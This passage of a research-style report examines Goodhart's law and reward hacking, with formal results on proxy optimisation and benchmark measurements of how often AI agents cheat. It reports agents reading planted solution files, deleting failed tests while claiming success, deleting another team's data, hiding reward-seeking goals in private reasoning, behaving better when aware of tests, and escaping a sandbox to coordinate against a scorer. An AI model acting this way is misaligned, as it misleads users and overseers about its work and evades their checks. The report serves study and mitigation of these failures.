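Testing a grader on fresh attempts shows how often it misjudges a typical attempt. But if an agent writes a hundred versions of the nightly program and submits the one with the highest score, that version isn't typical. Versions that the grader overrates are more likely to score highest, so the winning score is less trustworthy than the others.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. In 1975 he observed that statistical patterns usually break down once someone tries to use them for control. People now usually quote *Goodhart's law* in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

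### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise the four.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal don't match perfectly, so choosing a high score partly means choosing a large error. For example, a program's measured time varies between runs, so the version with the shortest time is probably a fast one that also had a lucky run.

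In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones. Among ordinary rewrites of the nightly program, faster ones are usually better designed, but a version that finishes in three seconds probably no longer reads the bank's file.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but improving the proxy doesn't improve the goal. When a night's log has few warnings, all the payments have usually matched. If the company rewards the agent for a log with few warnings, the agent can delete the line of code that writes them, which doesn't reduce the number of unmatched payments.

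In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy. An agent might work out which ten nights the company tests and write special code for them.

In the first three cases, the grader can work exactly as written and still give a misleading score, which supports the claim that specifying goals depends more on evidence and measurement than on software engineering. The fourth case supports it only partly, because tighter permissions might have kept the agent from learning the dates of the test nights.

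### The best of a hundred

Suppose each attempt has a true value V, and the grader adds an error E, so the score is

S = V + E

Suppose also that V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

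How much of that is true value? For normal distributions centred on 0, the average true value of attempts with score s is

s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winning score is true value, or about 1.77. The other half is error.

A company that expects a true value of 3.55 from the best of 100 attempts will get 1.77 on average, which is still much better than the average of 0 for a random attempt. With 10,000 attempts, the winning score averages 5.45 and the true value 2.72. Larger grading errors raise the winning score but lower the winner's true value. If the standard deviation of E is 3 instead of 1, the best of 100 attempts scores about 7.93 on average, but its true value is only 0.79.

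In this model, more selection never lowers the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to argue that if more optimisation makes the results worse, another mechanism or a different kind of error must be responsible.

### When a few errors are enormous

The company's score for helpful code changes depended on an estimate of how long a maintainer would have needed. Most estimates might be off by a few minutes, but occasionally someone might enter a time in seconds as if it were minutes. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows.

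Suppose true values are still standard normal, but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x of at least 1. Among a million attempts, the largest error will probably exceed 1,000, while the highest true value will be about 4.9. The attempt with the highest score is almost certainly the one with the largest error. Because errors are independent of true value, that attempt's true value averages close to 0, about the same as a random attempt's.

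*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises without limit, the average true value of the attempts that reach it falls back to the average for all attempts. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, their average true value also rises without limit.

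They also show that heavy tails can defeat a common safeguard. When developers train a language model against a learned reward, they often penalise it for departing from the original model's behaviour. The usual measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the trained model's probability of producing output x, and Q(x) is the original model's. Choosing the best of n attempts gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100.

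In the 1/x² example, the original model produces an output whose reward exceeds its true value by more than a million once in a trillion attempts. Suppose training raises this to once in 100,000. The average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. The model behaves as before in almost every attempt, so the true value hardly changes. By making the rare error even larger, training can raise the reward without limit while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero.

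This may not be how current reward models fail. Kwa and colleagues sampled from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for unusually high-scoring inputs found no enormous rewards, though it could cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Capping the reward prevents the problem, and the formula from *Accelerate Bench* can never exceed 1. But a cap can introduce its own error. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

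Optimising a measure can still fail when its errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on true value. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the grader makes light-tailed errors, averaging zero, on attempts with a true value between −1 and 1, and scores all other attempts perfectly. If the errors vary enough, the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre attempts whose errors happen to raise their scores, however many attempts there are.

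El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that true value and the measure's error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and true value varies more, optimisation still raises true value without limit. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which errors tend to be larger when true value is smaller, and optimisation then drives true value to its minimum. An agent that cuts corners and hides having done so could produce errors of this kind.

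### Proxies that cannot be exploited

The company might hope for a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation pressure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average totals that a policy earns under the true reward and the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite ways:

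J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*. One reward may treat two policies as equal when the other doesn't.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true value. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable because a higher proxy score never means that fewer rooms are clean.

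That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and does nothing else. This earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward but 0 under the proxy, so the two rewards now rank these behaviours in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, any two rewards can be hacked, meaning that a change of policy can raise one while lowering the other, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it rates every policy equally.

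The simplest version of the proof assumes that two non-trivial rewards, the true reward and a proxy, never rank two policies in opposite orders. Some policy is then best under both, and another is worst under both. An agent that chooses between these two at random can achieve any average in between, depending on the odds. Suppose a third policy is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best policy under the true reward, but only as good as a 40 per cent chance under the proxy. A 50 per cent chance is then worse than the third policy under the true reward but better under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

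This result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that act almost predictably, but it doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. If the company lets its agent choose only among 20 approved configurations, there are 190 pairs, and it could in principle check them all. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that the company has found it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a list of two policies, the one that is best under the repaired reward and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired reward is unhackable for that pair.

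The definition is very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward disagree about how to rank just two policies, even if no agent would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a better one would set a minimum acceptable true reward. That is closer to Sienicki and Sienicki's test, which requires only the highest-scoring options to be acceptable.

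### Leaving out something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study goals that omit something people value. Suppose speed and recovery (the ability to resume after a power cut) compete for 100 units of the company's computing capacity, and that the true value of a program is

log(speed) + log(recovery)

The company mentions only speed, so the agent keeps moving capacity from recovery to speed.

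| Speed | Recovery | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The company gains at first because the old program devoted too little capacity to speed. After the halfway point, every further increase in speed does more harm than good, and the loss grows without limit as recovery approaches zero.

The general theorem assumes that more of every attribute is better, that limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and that the proxy covers only some of them. The agent is also assumed to push the proxy as high as it can. True value then eventually falls below any given level, whatever optimisation method the agent uses, if two further conditions hold. Any extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

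The result depends mostly on the assumption that resources are shared, which gives the agent a reason to take from whatever the proxy omits. The amount it can take also matters. If the company reserves 40 units for recovery, the agent stops at 60 for speed, and the true value is 7.78, which is better than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent can't change the omitted attributes at all, every gain in score on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true value. But the company would have to protect things it hasn't thought of.

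Adding something to the reward can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in one simple environment, even a small reward for a useful intermediate stage makes the agent stay at that stage. Reaching the real goal gives a larger reward, but the agent then has to wait a long time before it can get any more reward.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe goal would have to contain. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. People could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list. The agent also needs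 fallback outcomes, because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable. Under certain conditions, the information needed is roughly the amount that identifies one safe outcome multiplied by the number of fallbacks.

Their main theorem assumes that an agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. In a second version, the agent can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. That still seems too pessimistic for language models, which can probably infer from "don't lose payments" that they shouldn't lose invoices either.

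### Measuring the turning point

These theorems don't establish how much optimisation it takes before the results get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this in an artificial setting. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Smaller models trained on its choices served as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

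Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward R, measured from the starting model's average, followed one formula for choosing the best of n answers and another for reinforcement learning:

Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly it erodes. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would disappear at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers.

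Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews work in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion when trained with such methods.

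Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation is useless without more data, and data helps slowly. On this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted about as well as its square root. They also used neither human judges nor actual reinforcement learning.

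The problem can be worse for agents that take many steps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games that had a visible reward and a hidden score for the intended goal. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models could already earn some reward at the start, so they settled on strategies that worked locally before discovering safer ones.

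The theorems describe what happens in the limit or show that a bad policy exists, so they don't prove that every proxy fails at the optimisation pressure people use in practice. A company that picks the best of 100 programs may be well short of the turning point. Experiments are needed to find out how often current agents exploit flawed criteria. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

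### What the company can do

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy containing very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it only a little. The proxy keeps rising after the true value has started to fall, so the company needs a second measure, such as results on held-out nights, to tell when to stop. But if it saves 1,000 versions and keeps the one that does best on those nights, it is also selecting for errors in the second measure.

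A penalty for departing from known behaviour may add little to stopping optimisation early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings. A change with a small KL divergence can also have a large effect. For example, an agent could corrupt the accounts by deleting the one line that merges late payments. The penalty also makes it harder to find new methods, which are a main reason for using a capable agent.

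Combining several measures works well if their errors are independent. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four independent scores raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24, out of a possible 2.51. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the figure is only 1.97, and adding more graders cannot raise it above about 2.05. If one grader makes an enormous error, a quarter of it also remains in the average. Taking the lowest of the four scores is safer, because an attempt then wins by error only if all four graders overrate it. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such pessimistic scoring and groups of reward models can reduce overoptimisation. Training can still lead an agent to exploit mistakes that all the graders share.

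The company can also renew the measure during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold reward. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test its prediction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that the gains from repeated retraining diminish.

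Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can guarantee steady improvement if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most and the agent doesn't waste resources. In the earlier example, the company would reward speed until speed and recovery each had 50 units, then stop the agent or change the goal. Somebody has to notice when the agent reaches that point, unless the agent treats its reward as uncertain and asks. An agent that works overnight may pass that point while everyone is asleep.

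## How often current agents exploit flawed criteria

In researchers' tests, language-model agents from 2026 exploited flawed criteria in anywhere from under 1 per cent of attempts to nearly all of them. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests, since the same model can have a rate near the bottom of that range on one test and near the top on another.

### Catching an agent at it

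The most direct method is to plant a shortcut and watch whether the agent takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder to each with the official solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. They logged every access to those files. When the prompt contained no warning, five agents opened the files in 23 to 48 per cent of runs. In runs with a mild warning, half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the run, which suggests that agents often found the folder while looking around rather than after failing to solve the task.

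The log misses every other kind of cheating, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. But opening a file isn't always cheating. The note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The log counts that run as a hack, though many managers would be satisfied with how the model behaved.

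Hidden tests can catch shortcuts that involve no forbidden file. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked agents to predict a number from a table of data. In one of their three tasks, each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer, and the number is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here x is the row's features, β is the weight of each feature, and bₑ is an offset specific to the entity and independent of its features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can raise its public score by averaging an entity's earlier values. This fails on the hidden test, which has only new entities. Two AI judges with access to the hidden scores classed 82.5 per cent of runs on this task as reward hacking, and 57.1 per cent of runs across all three tasks and seven agents.

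This shortcut is cheating only if the predictions have to work for new customers. A shop that wants forecasts for its existing customers would want the agent to use what it knows about each one. Half of the prompts didn't mention validity, but the other half warned against such shortcuts, and agents still took them in 54 per cent of those runs.

An AI judge can also look for cheating by reading the record of a run. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such a judge with hidden tests and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a similar monitor, which labels a run as cheating if the agent leaves the permitted scope or breaks the rules. Because the monitor may miss cases, the institute treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

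The agent's written reasoning often helps the judge. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents long data-processing and programming tasks with natural opportunities to cheat. On these tasks, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72 per cent of their exploits, typically by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. A monitor that relied only on such statements would miss the other 28 per cent.

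All of these are artificial tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges to read about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. In the public dataset, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of sessions, and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent. "Severe" meant blatant or with serious consequences. In one example of overselling, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set.

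In Transluce's own sessions, the two figures were 0.1 per cent and zero. The study's headline figure of about 2 per cent describes the public dataset, and the rate of severe overselling across all the sessions is about 1 per cent. Nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the users, the models or the work. Overselling also differs somewhat from reward hacking, because in most sessions the only grader is a user who reads the agent's summary.

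User complaints are easier to collect than sessions, but calculating a rate from them would also require a count of the sessions that nobody complained about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports from users, 217 of which an AI classifier labelled as reward hacking.

### One model, many rates

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of any model compared. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between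 8.0 and 19.5 per cent.

Gray Swan counts cases where an agent reaches its goal by crossing a boundary, as well as cases where it fools a scorer. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A test that checked only for edited graders would have missed this.

Claude Opus 5 took this test and three others. Roth and colleagues give only the range of results across four models, including Opus 5, for ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie.

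| Test | What the test counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 78–100% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening a planted solution or test file | 31% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, general warning | The same | 17% |
| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, defeating the task's purpose or crossing a boundary | 14% |
| EvilGenie | Exploiting the tests for a programming problem | At most 2% |

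The ImpossibleBench figure is so high partly because no honest solution can pass its tests. An agent can only cheat, fail, or point out the contradiction, and most agents habitually try to make tests pass. The other evaluations allow an honest solution, so they measure how often an agent chooses the shortcut instead.

Agents also cheat more often on harder tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has standard and hard versions of each task. Both offer the same opportunities to cheat, but an honest solution typically took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. Exploit rates were higher on the hard versions for all 13 models, rising from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for OpenAI's o3. Roth and colleagues also saw more cheating on harder tasks. This fits the idea that an agent cheats when the shortcut is simpler than the work, as it would if it were trying to save effort.

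Some studies instead measure how often agents can cheat when told to. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models succeeded on 409, or 22 per cent. This figure measures the benchmarks' weaknesses, not how agents behave when nobody asks them to cheat.

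Even the ranking of models depends on the test. Of the four models that took all three tests, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. If these two tests measured the same underlying tendency to cheat, they should rank models similarly, so the results are at best weak evidence that they do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, argues against pooling reward-hacking rates from different settings into a single rate. It recommends that reports state what counts as one attempt, whether the agent could inspect the tests, how many runs there were, how the researchers identified an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

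### What a low rate shows

The low rates are estimates from a limited number of runs. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. If that means 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8 per cent corresponds to one run. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent, but not the gap between either figure and 62.8 per cent.

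Small rates also add up over many tasks. If an agent has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others, it has about an 80 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks. The company with the nightly program might see a lower rate, because its tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, or a higher one, because its tasks may be harder. Two Claude models had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* but had exploit rates of 1.2 and 1.8 per cent on the hard ones, although for a single model an increase that small could be chance.

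An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which can change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt of a task with a planted shortcut, telling the agent that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

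This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line might also have acted as an instruction, since it implies that somebody cares how the agent behaves. But if Fable 5.2 cheats less when it knows about a test, it may also cheat less in tests it recognises without being told. On most of peralice's planted shortcuts, it almost never cheated. But it did exploit a real flaw in the grader for a task from an ordinary benchmark, and peralice thought it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. A good result on planted shortcuts may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats flaws that nobody planted.

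Anthropic's audits look inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the signs were connected to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how much to adjust the results.

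### Learning what the grader likes

An agent may have learned to pursue whatever it believes a grader rewards. Such an agent would behave well whenever the grader rewarded good behaviour, so an ordinary test couldn't distinguish it from one that cares about the intended goal. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

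They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite, and the other read the reverse. The *grader gap* is then

gap = P(style, when the grader prefers it) − P(style, when the developer prefers it)

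where P is how often the copy uses the style. Suppose the first copy uses it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the developer would have a negative gap.

The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. It stayed close to zero when the researchers set the developer against the user instead, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. In a test of honesty, the model could finish the task only by breaking a promise. Whether a late version of the model kept the promise depended heavily on which behaviour it thought the grader rewarded, while for an early version this made little difference.

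These results are about the model's actions, which are stronger evidence than what it wrote about its grader, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured an open model before and after other researchers trained it to reward hack, and its gap rose from 33 to 86 points. But the main result comes from a single training run. A finished product also goes through safety training, which might reduce the gap or might only teach the model that graders reward honesty.

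The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides similar evidence from two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The model whose later training relied on reinforcement learning had an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

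### From cheating to worse

Training on a flawed criterion can affect behaviour that the criterion doesn't measure. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where cheating worked. Around the time the model's successful cheating passed 2 per cent of attempts, its results worsened on all six of Anthropic's tests for other misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* lists sabotage of safety research and cooperation with hackers among the results. When researchers asked the model about its goals, it gave a friendly answer but wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to maximise reward.

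Nobody had trained the model to do any of this. When Anthropic penalised cheating in a comparison run on the same tasks, the other misbehaviour didn't increase. So the cause was probably learning to cheat, rather than the coding tasks or the documents.

The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread from minor to serious cheating. After training on examples of cheating that did minor harm, models cheated on 78 per cent of tasks where cheating would do serious harm, up from 28 per cent. The tasks were all invented and had a similar structure, which probably helped the behaviour carry over.

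In August 2026, Anthropic studied the question again using a model it had deliberately trained to seek reward. According to Faisal's summary, cheating learned in training led to more serious misalignment later. Because the training was deliberate, the study can show what a reward-seeking agent would do, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Even if the company doesn't train its own agent, it depends on criteria that the agent's developer wrote. If the developer rewarded the model for passing weak tests, the model may carry that habit into the nightly program, even though the company's own criterion is sound.

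### Agents that work in teams

Most of these rates describe agents working alone. If agents copy one another's cheats, they will be a poor guide to how often agents cheat in a team. If the company uses ten agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of cheating on its own, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one will cheat. If all the others then saw the cheat succeed and half copied it, the average rate across the team would rise from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The real figure would depend on how much the agents see of each other's work and how readily they copy it.

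Large groups of agents can also look for exploits together. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate exchanged more than 70,000 messages to find ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Fixing the criterion or changing the agent

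The company can remove the opportunity to cheat, tell the agent not to, or choose an agent whose training makes it less inclined to.

Removing opportunities to exploit the criteria has the best-measured results. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, restricting file access, protecting the grading code, checking each step and randomising some intermediate results together cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The success rate went from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Protecting the grading code and enforcing strict output formats together cut exploits by about 42 per cent without the other changes, and restricting file access alone cut them by about 37 per cent, so no single change was enough.

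Fixing the setup can also reveal that the agent was less able than it seemed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that scored 100 per cent on a test of contract analysis after finding the expected answers in files left over from earlier runs. When the researchers removed the files and the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1 per cent.

Roth and colleagues tested four instructions, ranging from a vague warning to an explicit ban, with uneven results. The table shows the average results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and lists Gemini 3.1 Pro separately because it behaved very differently.

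| Instruction | Four agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 48% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 18% | 60% |
| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 4% | 52% |
| Don't open files with solutions or tests | 1% | 7% |
| Don't read this folder | 1% | 16% |

The vague warning roughly halved cheating by the four agents. It is also the most realistic warning, since a company usually doesn't know which flaws remain. The precise instructions worked much better, but anyone who knows enough to write "don't read this folder" could usually remove the folder. Even an explicit ban leaves room for interpretation. GLM-5.2, which had already run some of the forbidden files, reasoned that the instruction only covered reading them.

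Warnings were much less effective against the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH*. The rate fell from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and one model, GPT-5.4, accounted for most of the drop. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made no measurable difference. One reason may be that these shortcuts resemble normal data analysis, whereas a folder of official solutions is easy to recognise as something to avoid.

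The two benchmarks also show different kinds of fault. Tighter permissions would have kept agents out of the planted folder, so those cases count against the claim that specifying goals depends more on evidence and measurement than on software engineering. The *BAITBENCH* cases support the claim. The scoring program worked as written and the agents used data they were free to read, but the public test contained entities from the training data, so the score didn't measure what it was supposed to.

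Changing an agent's training, like giving it a vague warning, could stop it from exploiting flaws that nobody has noticed. Gray Swan's results suggest that training can help, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent, though the two models may differ in many other ways. In Anthropic's 2025 study, penalising cheating during training prevented the wider misbehaviour. But developers can only penalise the cheating they detect, and the model in the *Singapore Consensus* example responded to a penalty by hiding its plans.

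Developers use both approaches. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment this severe. It has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour, and is expanding the training meant to give its models better aims. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models improve.

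The repairs come first because the company can make them without knowing the agent's motives. It can move the comparison script out of the agent's reach, keep the test nights secret and add nights with late payments. It can then rerun the agent to see whether the cheating stops. If the agent finds another way to cheat, the company has learned about another flaw in the criterion and something about the agent.

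## Goals written in words: ambiguity, judgement and asking

Some apparent cheating may be misunderstanding. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played a single game of chess against a strong program. The prompt described the game as a test of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. The model could access a chess engine, a program that plays better than any person. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and did not mention the engine in its final report.

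Hoang then changed the wording, in some versions by linking the phrase "your own ability" to a file with a short definition.

| Wording | Games in which the model used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could fairly count the tools on its machine as part of its ability. Failing to guess an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a rule, and results from the first prompt couldn't show which had happened. Results from the new wording support Hoang's reading, because when the prompt said "your own reasoning", the model gave up nearly certain wins to comply and lost nine games out of ten.

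There are still reasons to doubt that the model simply misunderstood the task, though. The prompt listed the available programming tools and left out the engine, and anyone who wanted to know how well the engine plays could have run it without GPT-6 Astra. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. The new wording may also have worked because it showed the model what the evaluator would approve of, rather than because it cleared up a confusion.

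A reader, Brendan Long, replied that a user needs to know which wording will work before making the request. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt in three games each, 123 games in all, before picking five for the ten-game tests. The company with the nightly program can't run its task that many times to find a safe phrase. Even the best results leave some doubt, since a model that used the engine in a quarter of all games would still have about a 6 per cent chance of not using it in any of ten games.

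The wording of the task left open whether the engine was outside it. If it was, the case looks like one of loose permissions, because deleting the engine would have prevented the problem, and it would count against the claim that specifying goals is mostly about evidence and measurement.

### Why more words don't end ambiguity

The obvious remedy is to define the terms. But a definition is made of more words, and "your own knowledge" was a definition.

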